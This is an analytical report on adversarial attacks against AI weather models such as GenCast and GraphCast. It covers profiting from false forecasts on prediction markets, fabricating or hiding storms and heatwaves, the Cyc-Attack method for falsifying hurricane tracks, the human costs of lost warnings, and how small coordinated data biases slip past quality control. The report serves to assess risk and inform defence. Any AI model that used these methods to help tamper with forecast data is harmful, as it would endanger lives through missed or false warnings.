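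An attacker could profit from a false forecast that temporarily moved a contract's price, even though the forecast would not settle the bet. The attacker would need to buy cheaply and sell before the forecast proved wrong.

Crosier's results suggest that this would be difficult. Crosier used five years of Kalshi prices for seven American cities to infer the market's forecast of the next day's maximum temperature. By the end of the first hour of trading, the market's error was about 10% smaller than that of the best public forecast, the National Blend of Models, which combines many models. The market was more accurate in six of the seven cities. Its forecast did not react to new updates of the public forecasts. Between updates, the National Blend moved four times as far toward the market's forecast as the market's forecast moved toward the National Blend.

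An attacker who altered only the National Blend would therefore probably not move the price much. But Crosier's results do not rule out other routes. Traders may react to the individual models that go into the blend, which often come out earlier, and a false forecast in one of those might influence them. The results also concern the market's response to normal updates, and traders might behave differently if a respected model suddenly predicted record heat.

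Under an agreement with Kalshi, The Weather Company plans to show Kalshi's probabilities to some users of its website and app. Someone could then try to change what those users see by placing large bets, without touching any weather data. Other traders could profit by betting against a price that was clearly wrong, so keeping it wrong could become expensive.

Kalshi's agreement also makes the Paris method harder to repeat, because The Weather Company now checks the readings before Kalshi settles the bets. It compares them with nearby stations and with model analyses, and it can draw on more than 400,000 personal weather stations. The check covers some of the weather contracts (Gil, 2026, *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*). The check should catch a jump of 5 °C at one station, but it may miss an error of half a degree, which can be enough to win when a contract covers a range of only two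 degrees Fahrenheit.

Investigators can also trace the money. Other traders could see that the bet of 15 April was unusually large for that account and how much it made. Identifying the person behind an account is harder. ANJ found that Polymarket did not verify the identity of its French and European users, and NPR notes that the bet took place on the company's unregulated overseas exchange. KEDM's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports that the company carries out its own investigations, though those cases concern elections.

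Electricity traders have less anonymity. In the European Union, they have to register with a national regulator and report their trades, and the law forbids manipulating the wholesale market. A firm that repeatedly sold large amounts just before a forecast proved wrong would leave a record under its own name. More anonymous markets have so far paid out only small sums, so an attacker who wants to make a large profit from a false forecast has to trade where the authorities know the participants.

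## Fabricated extreme weather and social disruption

An attacker who wants to spread disorder doesn't need to trade, so they leave no trading record. But the false forecast has to be extreme enough to justify a warning, and people have to believe it.

### Inventing extremes in GenCast

In their main experiment, Imgrund and colleagues tested whether they could fabricate forecasts of extreme weather at random times in 2022. Each attack targeted a single grid point at one of 100 places, which ranged from mid-sized cities such as Leipzig and Suez to Los Angeles and Ho Chi Minh City. They ran 1,500 attacks in all, covering three weather variables and noise limits from 0.02% to 0.25%.

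They describe an extreme as a value in the top 1% of measurements at a location, which would occur about seven times a year at two time steps a day. The procedure they used sets a higher threshold. They averaged the ERA5 record to find the normal value for each place and day of the year, then found the largest departure from normal in each year. They took the 99th percentile of these yearly maxima and averaged it over all grid points. At any one place, a departure beyond the 99th percentile of yearly maxima happens about once a century.

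The averaging produces one threshold per variable for the whole planet, which fits some places poorly. A temperature departure that is routine in a Siberian winter would be unheard of in Singapore. The global average for rain includes deserts and polar regions, so a total above the threshold might be an ordinary monsoon downpour in Ho Chi Minh City. A forecast that counts as extreme in the experiment would therefore not always lead to a local warning.

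| | Average noise increase needed for an extreme | Average change at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 metres per second |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
| Rain | under 0.05% | 221 mm in 12 hours |

These are averages over all the places. Imgrund and colleagues do not report the share of cities where the attack succeeded, so the results don't show how often an attack on a particular city would fail.

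The changes in the last column would make many forecasts absurd. Adding 24.6 °C to a 25 °C summer day in Leipzig would give a forecast of almost 50 °C, far above any temperature measured in Germany. The extra wind is 111 km/h, close to the 119 km/h at which a tropical storm becomes a hurricane. But an attacker who wants to be believed would change the forecast less. Reaching the threshold took about a third of the maximum noise for wind and temperature, and less than a fifth for rain, so more believable forgeries also need smaller changes to the data.

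### Why latitude made a difference

Attacks on cities farther from the equator needed more noise. The trend was statistically significant but modest, and even the most resistant areas needed less than the 0.25% limit. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that GenCast's input grid is the cause. Lines of longitude converge toward the poles, so a one-degree cell is 111 km wide at the equator but about 55 km wide at 60° north. They suggest replacing the grid with a mesh of evenly spaced points, which GenCast already uses internally, but they don't expect this to remove the underlying weakness.

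They do not explain how the spacing would help an attacker, but the noise budget is one possible explanation. The budget limits the average change per grid point, regardless of the area each point represents. A weather system of a given size covers twice as many points at 60° as at the equator, so altering it uses more of the budget. If this is the reason, the latitude effect comes partly from how the experiment counts noise. An attacker with a real satellite might not encounter it, because a polar-orbiting satellite passes over high latitudes more often than over the equator.

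Rain could also explain part of the trend. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour per degree of warming, so a fixed rainfall total is easier to reach in the tropics. Imgrund and colleagues averaged the required noise over all three variables, which hides any difference between them. Separate results for each variable would show whether rain contributes.

### How a forecaster decides to warn

Imgrund and colleagues write that their false forecasts of extreme weather would set off early warning systems in practice, but their experiment did not include the forecasters who decide whether to issue warnings.

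A false forecast could enter this decision through the US National Hurricane Center's routine. The centre publishes its forecast three hours after the start of each six-hour cycle, but Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, explain that some models take longer. NOAA's main physics-based model, the GFS, arrives about an hour too late. Forecasters therefore use an earlier run, which may be up to 12 hours old, and shift it to match the storm's present position. One false run could therefore influence two official forecasts. The shift also limits what an attacker could do, because each forecast starts from the storm's real position.

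Forecasters then combine the models. Suppose four models show a hurricane staying offshore and an altered fifth model puts it 500 km closer to a city. If all five have equal weight, the average track moves by 100 km. If the altered model has a weight of 40%, the track moves by 200 km. One of the centre's blending tools weights each model by its past performance, so an attacker has more influence by altering a model with a better record.

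Google DeepMind's hurricane model has earned a lot of trust. In 2025 its track forecasts were slightly more accurate than the centre's official ones in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours ahead, and more accurate in the eastern Pacific from 48 to 120 hours ahead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September 2026 the model was again more accurate than the official forecast and every other publicly available model.

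The centre issues a hurricane watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds, and a warning about 36 hours before. By then a real hurricane is visible in satellite images. An invented one would be missing from them, so it would make more sense for an attacker to alter a real storm's forecast track to show it heading for a city that it will miss.

A false snowstorm forecast may be harder to disprove. Winter storms on the US East Coast often form and strike within 24 hours, according to Carrier Management (2026), so two days ahead there may be no storm to see. Forecasters then depend on models to predict how cold air, moisture and the jet stream will interact. There is even less to look for before a heatwave.

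### When one model stands alone

New York's blizzard of February 2026 shows that forecasters can hesitate when only one model predicts extreme weather. Two days before the storm, the GFS was the only model that predicted massive impacts. Many forecasters distrusted it because of its past performance. They waited until Friday afternoon to say that parts of New York might get more than a foot (30 cm) of snow. The local National Weather Service office also held back its first alerts until Friday. "We don't like to put out warnings early," said David Stark, one of its forecasters. The storm began on Sunday and left nearly 20 inches (50 cm) of snow in Central Park.

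The caution that delayed the warning of this real storm would probably also have prevented a warning about a false one that appeared in only one model.

AI models had mixed success with this storm. Sutherland (2026) points out in *How AI Beat the Old Guard* that on 17 February, five days ahead, ECMWF's AIFS showed significant snow for New York while the centre's physics model showed no storm. Two days ahead, however, the AI forecasts were less certain than that of the GFS, which was right about the city but exaggerated the threat farther south. A forecaster could not have got the right answer by always trusting one type of model.

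Forecast models disagreed about Hurricane Melissa's track in October 2025. The GFS kept predicting a turn out to sea that never happened, and its average five-day track error was more than 500 miles (800 km), according to a hurricane specialist quoted by Gizmodo. Google DeepMind's model was the most accurate. NOAA reports that the National Hurricane Center's forecast for Jamaica, made four days before landfall, was off by only 11 nautical miles (20 km). The National Weather Service cautions against judging a model by one storm and notes that traditional models did better in other cases.

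Melissa is good evidence that experienced forecasters can choose well between conflicting models. But they know from decades of use which errors the GFS tends to make. That experience may help less against an error an attacker has designed, because it need not resemble any of a model's usual mistakes.

Imgrund and colleagues argue that a conflicting NWP forecast would not prove that the AI model was wrong, because AI models can predict real extremes earlier. Suppose an AI model has been alone in predicting an extreme 20 times, and was right 8 times. A forecaster would reasonably give its next lone alarm a 40% chance of being right. If an attacker had added one false alarm to the record, the figure would be 8 out of 21, or 38%. The forecaster would have no reason to suspect an attack, and 38% is still far above the 5% at which the user in the earlier cost-loss example would prepare.

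Disagreement therefore makes a false warning less likely but does not rule it out. It protects best against an attacker who needs an immediate, confident warning, because forecasters can wait for another model run. An attacker faking a hurricane, like one hiding a real one, would have to sustain the error, in this case through most of the seven forecasts the National Hurricane Center would publish between 72 and 36 hours before the supposed landfall.

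A correction can still come too late to prevent disruption. In February 2024, with no tampering involved, a snow forecast for Boston changed only the evening before the storm. From Sunday until the middle of Monday, forecasters had expected up to a foot of snow there. Axios' *Northeast snowstorm uncovers forecasting weak spots* (2024) describes how the models moved the heavy snow south on Monday evening. Boston got less than an inch (2.5 cm), while New York, which had expected an inch of slush, got a snowstorm on Tuesday morning.

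People may also react before a forecaster makes any decision. Because AIFS forecasts are open data, anyone can post a map from a single run that shows an extreme storm. Some weather apps also display model output without a forecaster's review. A frightening map could send people to the shops or onto the roads, although it could not by itself lead to school closures or an evacuation order.

### What a false evacuation could cost

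In slides about their attack, Imgrund and colleagues list mass panic among the dangers of a wrong forecast. Disaster sociologists have generally found that panic is rare, and the better-documented harms come from people doing what the authorities asked.

*One million dollars per mile?* (Whitehead, 2003) estimates that a hurricane evacuation of North Carolina's ocean counties costs about $1 million to $50 million, depending on the strength of the storm and the evacuation policy. The common rule of thumb in the title proved much too high. The estimate covers households' own costs, such as travel and lodging, but not the income businesses lose when they close.

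Closures in a large city can cost more than this. If a false snow warning kept 100,000 people from a day's work worth €200 each, the loss would be €20 million, or less if they made up the work later.

Hospitals face a harder choice because both moving patients and keeping them in a storm's path are dangerous. *The Economic Impact of Hurricane Evacuations on a Coastal Georgia Hospital* describes a hospital near New Orleans that evacuated before Hurricane Katrina, sending its sickest patients by ambulance and the others in wheelchair-accessible school buses. In 1999, Hurricane Floyd led to an evacuation in coastal Georgia but did not make landfall there.

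An evacuation can also kill people. In September 2005, less than a month after Katrina, Hurricane Rita reached Category 5 strength in the Gulf of Mexico, and huge numbers of people left the Houston area. Rita weakened to Category 3 and came ashore near the Texas-Louisiana border, well east of Houston (Knabb, Brown and Rhome 2006, *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Rita*).

Hurricane Rita directly killed seven people in the United States. The National Weather Service office in Lake Charles attributes more than a hundred other deaths to the evacuation and the aftermath. One entry in the National Weather Service record for the Houston area lists at least 34 indirect deaths, most of them during the evacuation, from excessive heat and from moving elderly people. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated a fire that killed 23 people on a bus carrying care home residents away from the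 storm.

Published counts of the evacuation deaths range from 60 to 107, according to US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita, FL Keys, Louisiana and especially Texas*. It is hard to tell whether the evacuation caused a death when, for example, a frail person dies after a day in traffic. But even the lowest count is more than eight times the number of people the storm killed directly.

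Hurricane Rita was a real threat, and the evacuation may have saved lives, though nobody can know how many. If the forecast had been fabricated, the evacuation would have caused deaths without saving any lives.

Later evacuations in Texas went better. The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* reports that more than 1.5 million people fled Hurricane Ike in 2008, after the state had improved its plans. Their trips took six to eight hours on average, compared with 18 to 24 hours in the evacuation for Rita. Of the 74 deaths in Texas that one assessment linked to Ike, only seven happened before landfall. A false alarm would therefore do the most damage in a place with poor evacuation plans, or soon after a real disaster has made people more willing to leave.

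Officials can't easily wait for a certain forecast before starting an evacuation. *Hurricane Evacuation Laws in Eight Southern U.S. Coastal States* notes that state officials receive notifications about 120 hours before a possible disaster, and that evacuation plans usually begin within 72 hours before landfall. Officials may therefore have to begin a day before the National Hurricane Center issues a watch. The attack on GenCast altered the data only 48 hours before the false event, which might be too late to trigger the evacuation of a large city. Altering the data earlier would give the error more time to grow, but it would also give the weather service more chances to correct it.

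### Whether people ignore the next warning

A false alarm could do more harm later if it led people to ignore a real warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and they disagree about how strong it is.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, which is the share of warnings that no tornado follows. They studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and used a regression to allow for other differences between them. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths per tornado were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The study measured real casualties rather than answers to a questionnaire, but it did not observe whether people took shelter. Areas with many false alarms might also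 differ in ways that the regression missed.

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, a 2015 survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues, found that people in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action. But people's impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the actual ratio in their county, so if false alarms did discourage them, it was not because they were keeping an accurate count.

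JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto came to a different conclusion in 2019. They surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people would take protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would shelter. What people say in a survey may differ from what they do when a siren sounds, so this result does not invalidate the casualty figures, but it makes a simple cry-wolf explanation less convincing.

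An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide, over a series of imagined nights, whether to salt a town's roads. A decision aid advised them, and the researchers varied how often its advice was a false alarm. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. Because the roads were imaginary, people might respond differently when their own families are at risk.

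Hurricane evacuations are a closer comparison to attacks on AI models than tornado warnings are. Tornado warnings usually come less than an hour ahead and rely heavily on radar, whereas an attack on a global model would produce a false event days in advance. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied residents of the Carolinas after Hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened the same coast in the summer of 1996. They concluded in *Crying wolf* (1998) that an earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people evacuated again. Two storms in one summer are limited evidence, but they suggest that one mistaken evacuation doesn't necessarily ruin people's trust.

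### One false alarm and a campaign

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so one more would hardly be noticeable. If an office has issued 100 warnings and 75 were false, one more false warning raises the false-alarm rate from 75% to 75.2%. Raising it to 85% would take 67 false warnings in total. Hurricane evacuations are much rarer, so people in a town that has had only one real evacuation in ten years would remember two false ones.

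An attacker who wanted to discredit a weather service would therefore have to deceive it repeatedly or cause one very conspicuous failure. The attacker would not need forecasters to believe the forecast. A forecast of almost 50 °C for Leipzig would be too implausible to cause a false alarm, but it could still make the service look incompetent if an app published it automatically.

People who learned that sabotage had caused a false warning might blame the attacker and forgive the weather service, or they might decide that its forecasts are too easy to falsify. If the mere possibility of an attack erodes trust, as Mahendran and colleagues fear, attackers might not have to alter any data, because every weather service makes honest mistakes like the one in Boston, and anyone can claim that tampering caused them.

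## Concealed disasters and physical harm

An attacker who wants to cause physical harm would make the forecast omit a real disaster or put it in the wrong place. Researchers have done this for several storms and one heatwave, but only in experiments on recorded data.

### Three disasters hidden from GenCast

Imgrund and colleagues attacked GenCast's forecasts of Cyclone Amphan (2020), the European heatwave of 2006 and Hurricane Katrina (2005). They altered the model's input two and a half days before each event's peak, keeping the changes within the noise limit of their main experiment. Without the attack, GenCast correctly predicted the location and extent of all three events at this lead time.

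Cyclone Amphan caused widespread flooding in Bangladesh, India and Sri Lanka. It grew much stronger a few days before landfall, as GenCast had predicted. Imgrund and colleagues altered the data from before it strengthened, aiming to minimize the forecast rain in a box around the area where the storm was due. The false forecast showed no rain there. The earlier forecast steps also looked natural. In them, the cyclone dropped its rain over the ocean and weakened before it reached land, so a forecaster checking each map would have seen an ordinary storm weakening at sea.

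However, the attack's score measured only rain. Cyclones also kill through wind and storm surge, the seawater that wind pushes onto the coast. Imgrund and colleagues give no figures for the forecast wind, so it is unclear whether officials would also have expected a small surge.

The attack targeted only the eastern part of the heatwave, but the heat disappeared from the forecast for neighbouring areas as well. This could help an attacker, since a heatwave with a piece missing would look stranger than no heatwave. But the attack lowered the forecast temperatures around the North Sea too far, to between 5 and 10 °C, which is typical of March and which anyone who had been outside that day would have doubted.

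The Katrina attack was meant to move the storm in the forecast rather than remove it. The hurricane had crossed Florida and was heading for New Orleans. The attack lowered the forecast wind at the real landfall site and raised it at another. Imgrund and colleagues then traced the storm's path by following the point of lowest air pressure, which marks the eye, and the path led to the false site. Although the attack targeted only wind, the low pressure moved too, so the forecast still showed one coherent hurricane. On a one-degree grid, the eye can only move in steps of roughly 100 km, so the attacker in this experiment could choose a stretch of coast but not a particular town.

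Imgrund and colleagues chose these three cases and report no success rate. Even if they had chosen three disasters at random, a method that works only half the time would succeed on all three one time in eight. GenCast's training data also cover 1979 to 2018, which includes Katrina and the 2006 heatwave but not Amphan. Nobody has tested whether events in the training data are easier or harder to hide.

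### Making a hurricane's track disappear

Emergency managers usually see a hurricane forecast as a track on a map. Separate software draws this track from a model's forecasts of pressure, wind and temperature. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes Cyc-Attack, a method that tries to falsify the track itself. The attacker specifies a false path and doesn't have to work out what weather would produce it.

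The experiments combined GraphCast with TempestExtremes, a program that applies rules written by experts. It finds points of low pressure with warm air above them, which is typical of tropical cyclones, and joins them into a track if they meet conditions such as a minimum wind speed. These rules have no useful gradient, because a small change in pressure usually doesn't change whether a point passes. Deng, Santos and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate TempestExtremes and calculated gradients through the network.

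The imitation was hard to train because cyclones are rare. At any moment, fewer than one grid point in 10,000 contains one. A simple version found 99% of the cyclone locations but also marked 0.67% of the other points, or more than 400 false cyclones per world map. Training the network on a small disc around each storm, instead of a single point, reduced the false cyclones to about 13 per map, but the network then found only 81% of the real locations.

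An attacker could alter either GraphCast's finished forecast or its two input states. The table shows how often each method produced the target track and what share of the tracks in the altered forecasts matched no target.

| Altered data | Storms | Length of forecast | False tracks achieved | Tracks matching no target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished forecast | From a set of 285 cyclones, 2019–2024 | 3 days | 56% | 5% |
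| Finished forecast | 10 major cyclones | 9.5 days | 75% | 8% |
| GraphCast's input | 10 major cyclones | 9.5 days | 65% | 24% |

The test was lenient. A false track counted as a success if at least half of its points were close enough to the target at the right time. For the longer forecasts, "close enough" meant within two degrees, or about 220 km. Still, the best existing method succeeded only 4% of the time when it altered the input. Cyc-Attack needed about nine minutes per attempt on a single powerful graphics processor.

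Some kinds of false hurricane track are easier to produce than others. Deng, Santos and colleagues altered GraphCast's input for Hurricane Zeta, which struck Louisiana in 2020, with five different aims.

| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the track | The track disappeared |
| Move it 755 km on average | The real track disappeared, but no storm appeared on the false one |
| Move it 480 km | The storm followed the start of the false track, then left it |
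| Move it 240 km | Success, with 40% of the target locations matched exactly |
| Move it 180 km | Success, with 50% matched exactly |

The attack succeeded in removing the storm's track but failed to move the storm a long way. This makes sense, because a false landfall requires the model to sustain a hurricane in the wrong place for days, whereas a storm only has to weaken a little to fail one of the tracking program's conditions. The storm may therefore still be in the forecast when its track is missing, and a forecaster who looked at the pressure map might see a deep low heading for Louisiana.

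The changes to the input were also much larger than Imgrund and colleagues allowed. Cyc-Attack could change a value by up to three standard deviations of the normal weather. One of the altered variables gives the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, usually around 5.5 km. Its highest value corresponds to about 6,030 metres in the real data and about 6,460 metres in the altered input. The excess is more than a quarter of the whole range in the real data, though Deng, Santos and colleagues call such values slightly out of range. They expect a stricter limit to solve this, but it would probably also weaken the attack, since they blame the existing limit for some failures with distant targets. Cyc-Attack is therefore good evidence that an attacker could control a track through GraphCast's input, but weaker evidence that the changes would pass quality control.

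### What a lost warning costs

*The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts* (Molina and Rudik, 2024) compares forecast and actual wind speeds in each county for the 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. When the forecast was 10 metres per second too low, a county suffered $220 million more damage than it would have with a perfect forecast, or more than $5,500 per person. Federal spending on recovery was also $20 million higher.

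Preparation explains at least part of this. Counties forecast to get hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protective measures before landfall than counties with a milder forecast. An attacker who hid the hurricane could therefore deprive a county of both the warning and that money.

Hiding a hurricane completely would cause an error larger than 10 metres per second. If the forecast were 30 metres per second too low and the cost rose in proportion, each county would lose about $720 million. This is a rough guide, because few forecasts that haven't been attacked are so wrong. Molina and Rudik also estimate that improvements in forecasting since 2007 have saved about $2 billion per hurricane, or 19% of the total cost. An attack that made the forecast for an average hurricane as inaccurate as in 2007 would therefore cost about $2 billion.

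Deaths are the main harm from wrong heat forecasts. *Fatal Errors*, an analysis of twelve years of US deaths, finds that more people die when the forecast is milder than the actual temperature, but that forecasts that are too extreme do not reduce deaths. Hiding a heatwave would therefore be more dangerous than forecasting a false one.

The heatwave that Imgrund and colleagues hid from GenCast gives an idea of how many lives could depend on warnings. *Quantification of the heat wave effect on mortality in nine French cities* cites a model that predicted 6,452 excess deaths in France in July 2006 if people had been as vulnerable as they were before 2003. About 2,100 occurred. France had introduced a national heat plan in 2004, after the much deadlier heatwave of 2003, but warnings were only one part of it, and people had also become more aware of the danger. The difference of about 4,350 deaths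 is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many deaths the warnings prevented. *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality* estimates that the 2003 death toll would have been about 74% lower if France had already adapted, but this figure also covers every kind of adaptation.

*The monetary benefit of early flood warnings in Europe* (Pappenberger, Cloke and colleagues, 2015) estimates that the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS), which sends forecasts to national authorities up to ten days ahead, brings a benefit of around €400 for every €1 spent. It puts flood damage in Europe at about €3.3 billion a year between 2000 and 2013, across about 18 recorded floods a year, or €183 million per flood. If a warning prevents 32.85% of the damage, as the paper assumes, losing the warning for an average flood would cost about €60 million. For the 2002 floods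 on the Elbe and Danube, which caused about €15 billion of damage, it would cost about €5 billion.

But EFAS caught only 55% of floods in the test period, and an attacker can't remove a warning that would never have come. The expected loss for a flood picked at random is therefore closer to €33 million. The result also depends heavily on how people respond to a warning. Almost all of the assumed saving comes from flood defences that someone has to operate in time, such as gates. If people only moved their belongings, the benefit in one of the calculations would fall from €159 to €28 per euro. *Flood early warning can significantly mitigate monetary damage* (Kreibich, Hudson and Merz, 2022) describes the evidence on how well warnings reduce monetary damage as sparse.

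Forecasts can also miss a real storm without an attacker. In October 1987 the UK's Met Office predicted severe weather four or five days in advance, but its models moved the worst of the storm south toward the English Channel as it approached. The storm struck southern England on the night of 15 October and killed 18 people in Britain. After an official inquiry, the Met Office improved its observations over the ocean to the south and west of the country and refined its models. An attacker who controlled the data from that part of the ocean might have caused the same failure, and it would have looked like an honest mistake.

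### The last 60 hours before a cyclone

Evacuations depend on forecasts of a cyclone's position and strength several days ahead, as *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) points out. The effect of a false forecast depends on which decisions people still have to make when it appears.

If a hurricane approaches the US coast at 20 km/h with dangerous winds extending 200 km ahead of its eye, those winds arrive ten hours before landfall and make travel unsafe. The National Hurricane Center times its watches and warnings by the arrival of dangerous winds, so both give ten more hours' notice of landfall than of the winds. The travel times in the table come from the Texas evacuations for Hurricane Rita (up to 24 hours on average) and Hurricane Ike (up to eight).

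| Hours before landfall | Distance of the eye | Decisions | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,200 km | A large city should already be evacuating | Satellites show the storm; aircraft can measure its wind and pressure |
| 58 | 1,160 km | Hurricane watch | The same |
| 46 | 920 km | Hurricane warning | Half a day of new positions shows where the storm is going |
| 34 | 680 km | Last chance to leave if the trip takes 24 hours | A full day of new positions |
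| 23 | 460 km | Officials open the last shelters | Coastal radar begins to detect the highest clouds |
| 18 | 360 km | Last chance to leave if the trip takes eight hours | Radar shows more of the storm as it approaches |
| 10 | 200 km | People have to stay where they are | Coastal stations record dangerous wind |
| 0 | 0 km | Landfall | Everyone can see the storm |

If an attacker altered the data 60 hours before landfall, as in the GenCast experiments, the false forecast would come too late to stop forecasters from issuing the watch. The altered data could first affect the official forecast published 57 hours before landfall, or the one at 51 hours if the model's output wasn't ready in time for the first. The false forecast might still lead forecasters to cancel the watch or hold back the warning. But to influence the decision to evacuate a large city, the attacker would have to start earlier.

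Forecasters would be able to see the storm the whole time. Weather satellites in fixed positions above the equator send new images every few minutes, and the attacker in these experiments falsifies the storm's predicted track without altering the images forecasters see. If the false track turned 30 degrees away from the real one, the storm would be about 125 km from its predicted position after 12 hours and about 250 km after 24 hours. Official track forecasts are normally wrong by well under 100 km at 24 hours.

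The attacker would have to change the storm's predicted track in every new forecast, and forecasters would see a repeated error like the one the GFS made with Hurricane Melissa.

The storm's future strength is easier to hide. A weak storm that will become a major hurricane tomorrow still looks weak in today's satellite images, so they would not contradict a forecast that it will stay weak. The attack on the Amphan forecast used data from before the cyclone strengthened. AI models have also underestimated the strength of real storms, so another underestimate could look normal.

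### How much warning an attacker could remove

Suppose forecasters in the example believed the false track until a full day of satellite positions proved it wrong. The correct forecast would return about 30 hours before landfall, or 20 hours before the dangerous winds arrive. That is enough time for people who need eight hours to reach safety, but not for those who need 24. An attacker could therefore remove about a day of warning for a well-observed hurricane. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that forecasters follow the altered model and ignore the others. If the attacker hid only the strengthening of the storm, people would still know it was coming but might not learn how dangerous it was until the last day.

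People can't see a heatwave coming as they can a storm, and a mild forecast gives them no reason to check it. But a late warning keeps much of its value, because deaths build up over many days. *How emergency departments might alert for prehospital heat-related excess mortality?* reports 300 excess deaths in France on 4 August 2003 and 2,000 on 12 August. If the daily number rose steadily, about 800 of the 14,800 deaths came on 4 and 5 August, so a warning two days late could still have helped most of the victims.

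The French warning system also makes a single false forecast less effective. According to *How to use near real-time health indicators to support decision-making*, its warnings depend on temperatures averaged over three days, so lowering the forecast for one day by 3 °C lowers the average by only 1 °C. Officials also monitor health data, which would show that people were falling ill even if the forecast stayed mild. An attacker could probably delay the warning by only a day or two at the start of a heatwave, unless they kept falsifying the forecast after measured temperatures had shown it was wrong.

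A flash flood can follow heavy rain within a few hours. The storms that cause it are often too small for a global model with grid points 30 km or more apart to represent, so local warnings rely mainly on radar and rain gauges. An attacker who altered a global AI model could remove the early warning, a day or two ahead, that heavy rain was likely somewhere in the region. Emergency services might then have fewer people on duty. Radar would still show the rain, but the final warning may give people only an hour or two, so losing the earlier one matters more than it would for a hurricane.

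Warnings of slow floods on large rivers depend more on forecasts made days ahead. Under the rules that Pappenberger and colleagues describe, EFAS issued a formal alert only after three consecutive forecasts had shown a flood. This reduced false alarms, but a single forecast that wrongly showed no flood could interrupt the sequence and delay the alert by up to a day and a half. Since EFAS sent alerts only for floods more than 48 hours away, a delay could also prevent the alert entirely. Its forecasters could still send a less formal "flood watch". At the time, EFAS used only physics-based weather forecasts, so an attack on an AI model would not have affected it.

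An attacker could probably remove the most warning in places with few observations, because false satellite readings would have more influence on the analysis there. These places may also have no radar, few rain gauges and no national model to expose the error. Aircraft routinely fly into cyclones in the Atlantic, but not in the Bay of Bengal, where Amphan formed. In 2015 the JRC, the European Commission's research service, described gaps in Africa's flood warning systems.

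Satellite images would still reveal a cyclone in such a region, so people would probably get at least a day's notice if someone passed the warning on. But if the only flood forecast for a river comes from one global model, an attacker who falsified that forecast for long enough could leave people downstream with no warning before the water rose. No experiment has tested how much easier the attack would be where observations are scarce.

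## Detecting tampering and limiting the damage

Tampering does the least harm if the weather service rejects the altered data before running the forecast. Weather services already screen every observation, but they designed the screening to catch broken instruments and garbled reports, not data altered to avoid detection.

### What quality control catches

HIRLAM, a group of European weather services that developed a regional forecasting model, lists the usual steps for checking observations. Software first checks that each report is complete and discards data from sources blacklisted mostly for known poor quality. It then compares each remaining value with the short forecast and labels it "probably correct", "probably incorrect" or "incorrect". For instruments that measure at several heights, such as balloons, it also checks that the values are consistent with each other.

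JCSDA's *Generic QC Filters*, the documentation of a US centre for satellite data assimilation, gives one version of the comparison as a formula. The software rejects an observation *y* if

(*y* − *H*(*x*))² / σ²

exceeds a threshold. *H*(*x*) is the value that the short forecast implies the instrument should have measured, and σ is the usual size of the difference. The software can also estimate the probability that a reading is badly wrong and use it in a "buddy check", which compares neighbouring observations. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* describes a further stage inside data assimilation itself, where a reading that looks odd can lose influence without being thrown out.

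Suppose the short forecast and the thermometers in a region each have a typical error of 1 °C. They will then usually differ by about 1.4 °C (√2 °C). If the software rejects readings more than 5.7 °C from the forecast, four times the usual difference, it will usually catch a broken thermometer that reads 8 °C too high. But if someone makes 50 thermometers read 0.5 °C too high, almost all of their readings will pass, and they will also agree with those of their neighbours.

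Averaging the 50 readings reduces the thermometers' own errors to about 0.14 °C, but it doesn't reduce the error in the short forecast, which may be 1 °C too cold across the whole region. An extra 0.5 °C therefore wouldn't look unusual on any one day. If the forecast's errors varied independently from day to day, the average difference between the readings and the forecast over 30 days would typically be only about 0.18 °C without tampering, so the false 0.5 °C would begin to stand out.

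ECMWF does watch for sudden changes in the quality or availability of its data. *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF* (2014) describes a system that has triggered warnings of such changes since 2008. It covered only satellites at first, and ECMWF later added instruments on the ground, at sea and in the air. ECMWF also revises its list of excluded stations about once a month, which is fast enough for an ageing instrument but may be too slow to stop a trader who needs only one false forecast. *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising*, the op-ed by four scientists, points out that careful checks take hours or days, while forecasts have to go out on schedule.

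As a simpler safeguard, Lizerbram and colleagues suggest keeping each variable in an AI model within its physical limits, such as 0 to 100% for relative humidity. This would remove impossible values but not plausible false ones.

### The variance test

Imgrund and colleagues tested whether statistical methods could detect tampering that ordinary quality control misses. They treat the attacker's changes as extra noise on top of the natural errors in the analysis, so tampering always raises the total variance. They check for this rise with a chi-square test for variance, which divides each error by the standard deviation of the natural errors, squares the results and adds them up. For *n* untouched values the sum should be close to *n*, and a much larger sum suggests tampering.

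The test assumes that the natural noise never changes and that the defender knows exactly how large it is, two advantages that no weather service has. For each attack, Imgrund and colleagues estimated the smallest increase in noise that would produce a false extreme, then calculated how often the test would detect that increase.

| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM (older method) | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |
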